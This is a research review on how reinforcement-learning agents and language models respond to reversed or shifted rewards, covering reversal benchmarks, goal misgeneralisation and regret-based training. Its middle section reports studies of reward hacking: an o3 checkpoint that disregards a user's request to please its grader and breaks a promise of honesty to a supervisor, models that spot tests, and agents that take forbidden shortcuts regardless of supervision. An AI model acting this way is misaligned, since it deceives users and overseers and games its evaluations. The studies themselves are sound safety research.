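Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, tested agents that combined ordinary learned values with a separate fear of places where they had encountered pain. The researchers varied the weight of the fear from 0 to 0.9. In a grid with painful cells, increasing the weight at first reduced pain but increased the number of steps to the goal. At 0.9 the agents did worse on both measures, because they wandered in search of a painless route and kept entering painful cells.

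In another maze, a reward of 0.1 lay to the left and a reward of 1 to the right, behind cells whose penalties totaled at least 0.5. With discounting, the right side was slightly better. Fearless agents visited both sides about equally, while fearful agents increasingly went left. The fearful agents visited the right side too rarely for the value of its reward to spread back along the route.

Mahajan and colleagues reduced this drawback by tying the weight on fear to uncertainty, so that it was high while outcomes were hard to predict and fell as they became predictable. The agent then accumulated almost as little pain as with a fixed weight of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. In a virtual-reality task with 28 people, a model with this flexible fear also fitted participants' choices better than one with constant fear, although simpler measures of their behaviour showed no significant effect.

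### Avoiding the object, avoiding the place and doing nothing

An agent that touches no red objects may be avoiding red, avoiding the part of the room where red used to be, or barely moving. With the right baseline, the avoidance score defined earlier gives no credit for standing still, but many studies use cruder measures. Sanchez and colleagues, for example, reported survival time on the pavement, which would be perfect for an agent that turned on the spot for 150 steps. Since their agents almost never reached the goal, it's impossible to tell from the averages how much of the extra survival came from skilful avoidance.

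| Study | Separates object from place? | Separates avoidance from inactivity? |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes, the lava moves between layouts | Yes, timeouts count separately |
| Mohammedalamen and Bowling | Yes, they count each plant type in each half | Yes, the robot still waters familiar plants |
| Prasad | No, the danger stays on one route | Yes, with measures of freezing and forward movement |
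| Mahajan and colleagues | No, the painful cells stay put | Yes, they count steps to the goal |
| Sanchez and colleagues, pavement task | No, the road is both object and place | Not by survival time |

In Prasad's experiments, agents with the strongest penalty for seeing lava spent 1% of their time turning in place and still reached a goal. Agents penalized heavily for every movement spent all their time turning in place. Both groups would have scored perfectly on a count of dangerous contacts. Prasad also gave some agents penalties of the same size and frequency that did not depend on where the lava was, and these agents mostly kept taking the risky route. So the avoidance came from the link between the penalty and the lava.

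One change of layout can distinguish between all three explanations. Suppose the red object has always been in the north of the room, and the experimenter moves it to the south and puts a rewarded blue object in the north. An agent that avoids red will collect blue and not touch red. An agent that avoids the north will ignore blue and touch red about as often as an indifferent agent would. An inactive agent will touch neither. Making the red object drift towards the agent would also test active avoidance, because the agent would have to move to avoid touching it.

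## Language models when the payoffs change

The agents in the previous sections trained only in rooms and mazes. A language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, so it has already processed descriptions of rewards, penalties and rats pressing levers. This makes its response to a reversal harder to interpret.

A language model can encounter a reversal in three ways. In an experienced reversal, the outcomes of the model's own choices accumulate in its context, the text it receives as input, while its weights stay fixed. In a signalled reversal, the prompt includes a statement that the scoring has changed. Developers can also train the model further under the new rewards, which changes its weights.

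### Two options that swap payoffs

Psychologists study experienced reversals with a task in which a participant repeatedly chooses between two options. One option gives a reward on 80% of trials and the other on 20%. At some point the reward rates swap without notice.

A single loss is weak evidence of a swap, because the better option also loses one time in five. Suppose a participant is 95% sure that the left option is better, or odds of 19 to 1. A loss on the left is four times as likely if that option is the worse one, so the odds fall to 4.75 to 1 after one loss, 1.2 to 1 after two and 0.3 to 1 after three. This participant should switch after three losses in a row, or a little sooner if swaps are common.

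In *Reflection-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave this task to 16 models from 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and swapped the payoffs after 20 trials. The models that scored above 60 out of 100 adapted to the swap, but the five that scored below 50 did not. Most models tended to repeat a choice that had just won and abandon one that had just lost. The score is an imperfect guide because it compares how often a model chose each option with how often that option paid. A model that always picks the better option earns 0.8 per trial but scores lower than one that picks it 80% of the time and earns 0.68.

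In another of their tasks, one option always gave a reward and the other never did, and the two swapped every two trials. Repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss is right only half the time in this task. None of the models learned the pattern in 20 rounds.

Li and colleagues also had the models sort cards by a hidden rule that changed from shape to colour to number. Average accuracy fell from 80% on shape to 44% on colour and 26% on number, which is about chance with four cards. When shape became the rule again, accuracy rose to 76%. The models kept returning to shape, but because shape always came first, the test can't show whether they stuck with the first rule or favoured shape anyway. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that, in a similar card task, models typically responded more strongly than people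 to both positive and negative feedback.

### Models trained to predict human choices

Centaur is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Its developers proposed using it as a stand-in for human participants. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) ran it 32 times on a reversal task in which the payoffs swapped after 50 trials.

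Centaur reversed weakly on average, and its runs differed widely. In some, it settled on one option after a few trials and never switched. In others, it chose each option about half the time, as if at random. The original Llama model reversed more clearly.

Yet Centaur predicted a simulated learner's next choice in the same task better than Llama did. Namazova and colleagues explain how the two results can both be true. A player who switches only once in 100 trials repeats the previous choice 98 times out of 99. A model that always predicts a repeat is therefore nearly always right, but when it plays the task itself, it never switches from its first choice.

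In *S1CogBench*, Hou (2026) tested Minitaur, a smaller model fine-tuned on the same collection of human choices. In a task with two options whose payoffs kept changing, Minitaur chose the better one 49.0% of the time, no better than guessing. A general-purpose Llama model of the same size chose it 57.1% of the time, and the best of the seven open models did so 69.0% of the time. A model that predicts people's choices well in a reversal test may therefore be a poor guide to what people, or the model itself, would do after a reversal.

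### Reversal learning in 2026 models

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2. On each of 250 trials, the model chose one of two planets and won or lost 100 gold coins. The two planets' chances of winning were 80% and 20%, 50% and 50%, or 20% and 80%. These chances changed once the model had made 7 of its last 10 choices correctly, or after 16 trials if it had not. The three sets of chances came in a fixed cycle or in random order. The prompt warned that the better planet might change several times, so only the timing and direction of the changes were hidden.

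| Player | Switched after a loss (fixed / random) | Trials spent on the old option (fixed / random) | Wins in 250 trials (fixed / random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% / 4% | 19.6 / 27.4 | 84 / 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 24% / 21% | 7.2 / 10.1 | 126 / 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% / 21% | 7.3 / 10.9 | 120 / 131 |
| People | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time, but they switched after a loss much less often than people did. Ignoring a single loss can be sensible, as the odds calculation showed. The number of wins is also a weak measure of how well a player adapts. The two planets' chances always add up to 100%, so a player choosing by coin toss would win 125 times on average. People did only slightly better than that, because the payoffs change soon after a player finds the better planet.

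The figures for trials spent on the old option are also hard to interpret. No set of chances lasts more than 16 trials, so DeepSeek's averages must include trials after the next change. In random order, the same planet can also become the better one again after a period of even chances. The published formula then counts staying with it as a failure to adapt, which affects about a quarter of cases. This may explain why the models seemed more rigid in random order although they made fewer mistakes that reduced their rewards. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the rigidity to the less predictable environment.

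Their measure of regret is more informative. Each choice of the worse planet adds 60, the difference in percentage points between the two planets' chances. In the fixed cycle, DeepSeek's regret of 812 after each change corresponds to about 13.5 wrong choices, compared with 7.7 for GPT-5.2, 6.7 for Gemini and 5.9 for people. DeepSeek clearly failed to reverse, while the other two models were only somewhat slower than people.

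Wang and colleagues also fitted simple learning models to the choices. In the fixed cycle, DeepSeek's estimated learning rate was 0.42 after wins but only 0.03 after losses. Gemini learned about equally from both (0.25 and 0.26) but almost always chose whichever planet it currently rated higher, even when the difference was small. So two models can be slow to reverse for different reasons. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), by the same group, describes a similar combination of slow learning and near-deterministic choice in tasks where the payoffs never changed.

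The models had to answer with a single letter, so these figures may not carry over to models that can write out their reasoning first. *Can foundation models actively gather information in interactive environments to test hypotheses?* (2024) describes a game whose rules changed halfway through without notice. Even models that explored well struggled to adapt unless the prompt included aids for organising the evidence, such as summaries.

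Language models can also reverse their responses very quickly. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), a hidden context determined the right response to each of several stimuli. When the context switched, the accuracy of both people and models fell to nearly zero on the first trial. In sessions where they had worked out how the contexts were structured, after one error they also changed their responses to the other stimuli. In the remaining sessions, they relearned the responses gradually.

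### Telling a model that the scoring has changed

Stating in the prompt what is rewarded would seem to spare the model from having to discover it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3. The user asked for an odd number, but metadata showed that the grader, the program that scores the model's answers, rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

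They selected this example by hand and give two reasons not to base a measurement on such prompts. A model may not believe an implausible statement about its grader. It may also recognise the conflict as a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its choice of the user's preference was not evidence that it cared about users.

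Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded behaviour A and company leaders preferred behaviour B, while in the other's these were swapped. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so there was no behaviour to imitate.

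| What the model follows | Grader rewards A, leaders prefer B | Grader rewards B, leaders prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | A | B |
| The leaders | B | A |
| An old habit of doing A | A | A |

In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late o3 checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale, which allows for how close a rate is to 0% or 100%.

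The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it read any documents as the copy with the 87% rate did. A fixed habit should have persisted in both copies. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general, which is a reason to compare the two copies with each other and not only with the original model.

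The researchers also tested harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as its training progressed, while its choices between other authorities changed little. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

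To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known authority and confirmed that the method identified that authority. An earlier version, whose documents described only one authority, had failed this check. A model trained to please OpenAI's leaders was given documents saying that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leaders would want to follow the law, and adopted the style. The later version removes this ambiguity by describing two authorities that disagree.

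These results show that some reward-trained models change their behaviour when they come to believe the scoring has changed. But the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the figures may not apply to the released model. The actual rewards also stayed the same during the test, so it measures how the models respond to a belief about rewards, not how they respond to losing rewards.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds suite into text and gave four models prompts that described neither the goal nor the reward rules, so it did not test stated rewards. In the environment with a supervisor, the models took the forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. The two scores differ only in unsupervised episodes, so the gap would be about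 15 whether the model ignored the supervisor or took the shortcut only when unsupervised. The visible reward is more informative, because a model that took the shortcut only when unsupervised would avoid the visible penalty and could average about 40. The average of 28.1 therefore fits a model that ignored the supervisor.

Çağatan and Zhao tried stating the goal in an environment where a boat should complete laps but can earn reward by moving back and forth. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, but the model still had to work out how to do so. The reasoning version scored 48.4 without the instruction.

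### A proposed devaluation experiment

The third route is further training. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a version of the rat devaluation experiment for an agent built on a language model. They had not run it when they published the proposal.

The agent would first learn to earn rewards by responding to cues. One copy would train briefly and another for much longer. The experimenter would then make one outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Finally, both copies would respond to the old cues in an extinction test, which gives no feedback. Setting the reward to −1 instead of zero would turn the experiment into a reward reversal.

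In the silent version, as in any revaluation design, the agent needs a way to carry the new value from the separate phase into the test. It also must not make its old responses during that phase, or it could learn directly that they no longer bring reward.

Schulz and Scheuber want to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour in people. In an earlier experiment, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they had learned were worthless. The patients also knew less than healthy participants about which response earned which outcome. They may have had trouble using knowledge about outcomes, or their habits may have been too strong. These two explanations predict different results in the proposed experiment.

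| Explanation | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | After switching off the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Little difference, since both copies keep responding | Impaired | The agent keeps responding |
| Excess habit | Only the long-trained copy keeps responding | Intact | The agent stops responding for the worthless outcome |

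### Why text about habits is a problem

If the long-trained copy keeps responding and the briefly trained one stops, as in the classic experiments with rats, the agent may have formed a habit. But there is another possible explanation that doesn't apply to rats. Psychology textbooks describe this effect of devaluation, and a language model has learned to continue text as those books would. If its input suggests that it has made the same response thousands of times, it could behave like the overtrained subject in a textbook without having formed any link between cue and response.

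Schulz and Scheuber use a published study of anxiety to demonstrate the problem. In that study, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events, then fell after it read a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts, and all three correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 could therefore have been continuing the text, but a model with an anxiety-like state would give the same answers, so the original result can't show which explanation is right.

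A forecast like this requires an input that other models can read, which excludes a habit stored in an agent's weights. For such habits, the proposal includes a told copy, which is the agent before training, with its training history described in its context. If the told copy also keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the description alone was enough to produce the behaviour. If it stops, training probably had an effect that the description did not.

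The second conclusion holds only if the told copy can use such a description, which the experimenter should check on a separate task. Even then the conclusion is uncertain, because reading about a training history may affect a model differently from going through it. Training by reward can also strengthen a character that the model first learned from text, such as a stubborn or careless assistant, and the comparison with a told copy might not rule out this explanation.

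### Switching off part of the network

Intervening on the network can give clearer evidence because the input stays the same. The experimenter would find the part that links a cue directly to a response, switch it off, and run the agent again on the same prompt. A memorised textbook passage might explain the agent's behaviour in either run, but the prompt could not explain a difference between them. If the agent now stops responding for the worthless outcome, it had the relevant knowledge and a habit was overriding it. If it keeps responding, it probably fails to use what it knows about outcomes. The experimenter should also check that the intervention has not damaged unrelated abilities.

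This approach settled a long dispute about rats that become passive after shocks they cannot escape. In one theory, these rats learn that their actions are useless; in the other, passivity is the default, which rats learn to overcome when they can end the shocks. Researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the animals could end the shocks. These rats later became as passive as rats that had never had control, which supported the second theory.

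Language models pose a difficulty because their components are rarely so separate. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-4B's network activity that distinguished good outcomes from bad ones, and the model's choices depended on it more strongly after reward training in mazes. But replacing the sentence that announced the outcome still flipped 70% of the separation between good and bad outcomes along this direction, so the direction, which had looked like a record of value, partly reflected the wording.

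A designer can build separate components from the start. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, give an agent a habit module and a goal-directed module, and score each action as

score = (goal weight × value for the current goal) + (habit weight × habit strength)

where the two weights add up to 1. Suppose the goal weight is 0.6 and a habitual action has a strength of 0.9 but is now worthless. Its score is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which beats the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of an unhabitual action worth 0.5. Setting the habit weight to zero makes the agent choose the useful action. This shows what silencing would look like, but the agent did not learn its habits from rewards. They come from a collection of 571 human habits that the designers compiled, so the agent cannot show whether long training would produce one.

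### Which parts researchers have carried out

Schulz and Scheuber ran the forecasting test on the anxiety study. They also had language models review 43 published studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies of text-trained models used a forecast or a told copy to rule out extrapolation from text.

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) carried out the part of the test that trains identical copies by the consequences of their actions. Pairs of copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, played a text game in which they answered A or B twice. For one copy in each pair, "B, then A" earned a reward 90% of the time and any other answer 10% of the time. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new game with different letters, in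 which the rewarded sequence corresponded to the old one, its reverse or one of the other two possible sequences.

The copies that had controlled their rewards learned faster. Averaged over the four sequences, their expected score improved by 4.0 percentage points more than their twins' did, and the difference was positive in all eight pairs. The evidence about reversal is weaker. When Schulz repeated the experiment from eight other starting points, the advantage on the reversed sequence was only 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 1.8. All the copies had also practised that sequence in a second game throughout training, so it was not new to any of them.

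In another experiment, both copies in each pair trained on identical answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on the answers. That copy learned a new three-step task faster in all 16 pairs. Neither experiment devalued an outcome, compared brief with extended training, used a told copy or silenced a link from cue to response.

The results still matter for reversal tests that involve further training. In the first experiment, the faster learners started behind their twins on two of the four sequences. A model may therefore change slowly after a reversal because its earlier training left it slower to learn anything new, not because the old behaviour is more entrenched than in a faster model.

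## Training methods that make behaviour follow the intended reward

An agent is unlikely to stop collecting something that now loses reward unless its training gave it a reason to learn to stop. Researchers usually vary the training situations so that pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward than pursuing the right one. They have mostly developed such methods for objects that move, and few of the experiments below changed how much reward an object gave.

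### Varying the position of the coin

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with two agents. They trained one with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level and the other with the coin anywhere in the right-hand fifth. They then tested both on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The first agent failed as in the original experiment. The second fetched the coin wherever it was, although it had never seen one outside the right-hand fifth during training. The evidence is a set of video clips, some hand-picked and some randomly selected.

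How much variation an agent needs depends on the environment. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In a similar maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues left the cheese in the corner in most training levels and moved it in the rest. Standard training gave poor results no matter how far from the corner the moved cheese could be.

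Varying the coin's position during training teaches an agent to seek the coin, but not to respond to changes in the coin's reward. If that reward were reversed without any signal to the agents, Shah and colleagues' second agent would probably touch more coins than their first and so lose more reward.

### Training on both signs

Designers can prepare an agent for a signalled reversal by varying the sign of the reward in training and showing the agent which sign applies. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) did something similar in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*. Their agent stood in a simulated 3D room with two objects and received an instruction either to find one of them, such as a box, or to find something that was not a box. In the second case, going to the other object earned the reward. The agent trained on positive instructions for every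 object but negative ones for only some, and was then tested on negative instructions for the rest.

| Objects with negative instructions in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new negative instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

The agent that practised with six objects scored below the 50% that guessing would give, so it usually went to the object it had been told not to find. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a list of the other practised objects, without learning what "not" does to a noun in general. An agent can therefore follow both positive and negated instructions perfectly for familiar objects and still do the opposite of what it is told for a new one.

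The design of the network may matter as much as the number of examples. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in grid worlds with instructions such as "get something different from mud". Agents received a penalty for reaching an object that the instruction ruled out, so the same object could earn or lose reward depending on the instruction. This is the closest of this section's training experiments to a signalled reward reversal.

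Some of these agents followed new negative instructions after training on only about six. They succeeded when the filters in the network's image-processing layers lined up with the squares of the grid. Networks without this alignment did about as well on the training instructions but failed on new ones. The result comes from grid worlds, so it doesn't show that six instructions would be enough in a 3D room.

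León and colleagues also checked whether an agent was using its instructions. They gave it new instructions, some pointing to the rewarded object and others, which they call deceptive, pointing to the penalised one. An agent that ignored instructions would score the same with both kinds, however well it moved. They counted an agent as following instructions only if it earned about twice as much or more with the reliable ones as with the deceptive ones.

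To train an agent to handle reversals it discovers through experience, the sign of the reward has to vary without a label telling the agent which sign applies. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018) describes a suitable task, in which each of eight objects is randomly worth +2 or −1 for a whole 90-second episode. Once the agent has collected all the good objects, the same eight reappear in new places. The agent does well if it tries each object once and remembers what happened.

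### Agents that receive the reward weights

Designers can also give the network the reward weights as numerical inputs. Unlike with successor features, the network must then learn how the weights should affect its actions. In an early example, *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) fed the weights to both the policy and the value network, and a single agent learned to adjust its trade-off between travel time and fuel as the weights changed.

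De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) show in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that standard scores may not reveal whether such an agent uses its weights correctly. Suppose the weights for red and blue are sometimes (0.8, 0.2) and sometimes (0.2, 0.8). One agent collects four objects of the colour with the higher weight, and another collects four of the other colour. Over the whole test, both agents produce the same two outcomes, four red objects in some runs and four blue in others.

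A common measure called expected utility uses the best available outcome for each set of weights, so it gives both agents 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, although the second agent earns 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 every time. De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose checking the rank correlation between each weight and how much of that type the agent collects. In this example, the correlation is +1 for the first agent and −1 for the second.

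The weights are usually zero or positive, as in Alegre and colleagues' work on the option keyboard, so even an agent that follows them perfectly has not trained with a negative weight. Some training shortcuts, such as hindsight relabelling, narrow the range further. Hindsight relabelling replaces the weights the agent was asked to follow with weights that match what it achieved. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated hopper that falls over within a few dozen steps, so the network trains on the same narrow trade-off whatever weights the designer requested. Anyone training with both positive and negative weights should therefore record the weights used in the updates as well as those the agent was given.

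### Average return and worst-case regret

When reversed episodes are rare in training, ignoring them lowers average return only slightly, as an earlier calculation showed. It can still cause large regret, the gap between an agent's return in a room and the best return available there. Suppose every room contains four red objects, and a display shows −1 for red in one room in a thousand and +1 in the others.

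| Policy | Average return | Largest regret in any room | Worst return in any room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always collect red | 3.992 | 4 | −4 |
| Follow the display | 3.996 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand still | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The first two policies differ by only 0.004 points in average return but by 4 points in largest regret. An agent that always collects red loses 4 points in a reversed room where it could have lost none.

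Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two training objectives that correspond to these columns. Under maximum expected value, the standard objective, the best policy is the one with the highest average return on a fixed mix of training levels. Under minimax expected regret, the best policy is the one with the smallest expected regret when an adversary who knows the policy chooses the mix of levels that makes this regret as large as possible.

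### The two theorems

In distinguishing levels, pursuing the proxy can reduce true return by more than a set amount C, while in non-distinguishing levels it doesn't reduce true return. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

The first theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy within ε of the best average. If α is no larger than ε, training could find a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true return there. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, and therefore within ε. With α = 0.001, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, it loses at most 0.001 in training but more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows only that training could produce such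 a policy.

By the second theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible is also within ε of the best return in deployment. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle act optimally in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one in deployment. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best return on every possible mix has a worst-case regret within ε of the smallest possible.

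The guarantee assumes that the agent can observe the level, that the adversary can train it in distinguishing levels, and that the reward is correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that the last assumption may fail in unusual cases the designer did not think about. If the adversary misses the largest regret by up to δ, the bound loosens from ε to ε + δ.

The paper keeps the true goal fixed, so it does not discuss reward reversals. Its theorems would still cover a signalled reversal if the display counts as part of the level and the true goal is to maximise the displayed weight times the number of touches. Rooms with a negative display would then be distinguishing levels for the proxy "collect red".

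### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues approximated the adversary with two existing methods that each keep a store of 4,096 levels. Prioritised level replay samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret for further training. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall. The comparison method trained the agent on levels drawn from the fixed mix.

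The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents on no distinguishing levels at all and on distinguishing levels only.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy | Share that standard training needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | about 10% | every version worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
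| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% | most versions worked better at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% | depended on how regret was estimated |

The most advanced version was ACCEL using the true best return for each level, which the researchers calculated with a separate program. It was robust in all three environments, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was a distinguishing one.

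Longer standard training was only a partial substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, the wrong goal gradually disappeared as standard training continued past 200 million steps. With a smaller share of these levels, 1.5 billion steps of standard training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run for the same number of steps, though.

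The thresholds in the table also depend on how noticeable the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to encourage the wrong goal. With a single copy of each, even standard training was fairly robust at low shares.

### Where the method failed

An adversary can select only from the levels available to it. When distinguishing levels were very rare, prioritised replay seldom had one to keep, and it failed when there were none in training. ACCEL succeeded even then if its random edits could create distinguishing levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. For a reward reversal, the equivalent edit would change the sign on the display.

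The adversary also needs a good estimate of regret. When the researchers didn't use the separate program, they estimated regret as the highest return ever achieved in a level minus the agent's recent average there. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was poor. ACCEL did worse than standard training as a result.

A reversed room could mislead this estimate in the same way. If an agent collects all four red objects on every visit, its best return and its recent average are both −4, so its estimated regret is 0 and the adversary discards the room. If the agent collects only one red object on a single visit, its best return becomes −1 and the estimate rises to about 3. The method therefore needs enough random exploration for the agent to sometimes avoid red objects by chance.

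When the researchers tried 122 positions for the cheese in one maze, agents trained with certain methods failed when it was in particular ones.

Training for the best worst-case return, without considering regret, does not solve the problem. By this measure, standing still does as well as following the display in the table of policies above, because no policy can earn more than 0 in a reversed room. In Cheese in the Corner, when the adversary selected mazes for low return, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the mazes it stored for most training mixes. Agents trained this way did badly even in ordinary levels. An adversary that selects for high regret drops such mazes because the agent could not have done better in them.

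All of these experiments moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests. None changed the sign of a reward.

### When the agent cannot tell which sign applies

If the display is missing, no training objective can make the agent follow the sign. Suppose that in each episode the agent collects all four red objects with probability p and otherwise collects none. Its expected regret is 4(1 − p) in an ordinary room and 4p in a reversed one. Its worst-case expected regret is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 2 in both rooms.

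With one reversed room in a thousand, this policy averages 1.996 points, half of what the agent would get by always collecting red, yet it behaves identically in both kinds of room. Abdel Sadek and colleagues weaken their guarantee to allow for regret that no policy can remove, which they call irreducible. If every room in deployment is ordinary, the weakened guarantee allows a shortfall of 2 points, exactly what this policy loses.

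An agent that observes its rewards can do better, because touching one red object reveals whether the rewards are reversed. If it touches one with probability p and continues only if it gains a point, its expected regret is still 4(1 − p) in an ordinary room but only p in a reversed one. Its worst-case expected regret is lowest at p = 0.8, where it is 0.8 in both rooms. Some regret remains because the agent has to risk a penalty to learn which room it is in.

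### Keeping two reward hypotheses

If the training data fit two goals, a system could keep both and decide between them later. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this with a proprietary algorithm called ACE in *CoinRun*. Their agent first trained with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving rewards, and recorded what it saw. From these images and the original rewards, ACE produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

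A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two reward functions. For another agent, a person looked at an image of what each function rewarded and chose the one that rewarded the coin. That agent then trained on the chosen function for 100,000 steps in the new levels, still without real rewards. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 other levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
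|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Prudent, using both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| Using the hypothesis a person chose | 71.7% |

The last agent went back for coins that the standard agent had passed, which is better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages alone. But it still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and its algorithm is proprietary, so outside researchers can't examine it in detail.

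The experiment moved the coins but did not reverse their reward. In a signalled reversal, one hypothesis might be that red is always worth +1, and the other that red is worth whatever the display shows. When the display changes to −1, the two hypotheses give red an average value of 0, so a prudent agent would stop seeking red but would have no reason to avoid it. One answer from a person could settle which hypothesis to use. The method would fail in a silent reversal, because the images would be the same as before and ACE would have nothing new to compare.

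Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to two other ways to give agents outside information. Giulio Starace's 2023 thesis gave agents descriptions of the task in ordinary language. In 2024, Trinh and colleagues studied agents that notice an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert for help, with a penalty for asking.

### Feedback from a language model

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) replaced the human judge with GPT-4 Turbo. They trained an agent in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner, or in a region around it, and paused after two-thirds of the training. They then gave the model text versions of the mazes and the agent's paths. In 80% of queries, its output included the possibility that the agent could be learning to reach the location rather than the cheese.

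The researchers then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of runs. They presented each pair in both orders because GPT-4 tended to prefer whichever run came second. They trained a reward model to predict these preferences and used it to provide the reward for the last third of training, which took place in the original mazes. This method is useful when a designer can watch the agent in new mazes but has no reward function for them, since a designer with a reward function could train the agent there directly.

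The method improved test performance at seven of ten sizes for the region containing the cheese and matched ordinary training at the other three. The improvement was largest at size 4. There was none at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, so the reward model could never penalise an agent for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

GPT-4 was right 77% of the time when judging whether a path reached the cheese, compared with 50% for guessing, but it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as a hopeful sign that a model can supervise a task it cannot do. Newer models would probably judge the paths better, but that would not fix the failure at size 1, which came from the training mazes.

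The researchers tested the method only on moved cheese. A signalled reversal would raise the same difficulty as size 1. If the display is always positive in the rooms used for the last stage of training, the agent would never practise avoiding red, even though a language model might well prefer runs in which the agent avoids red when the display is negative.
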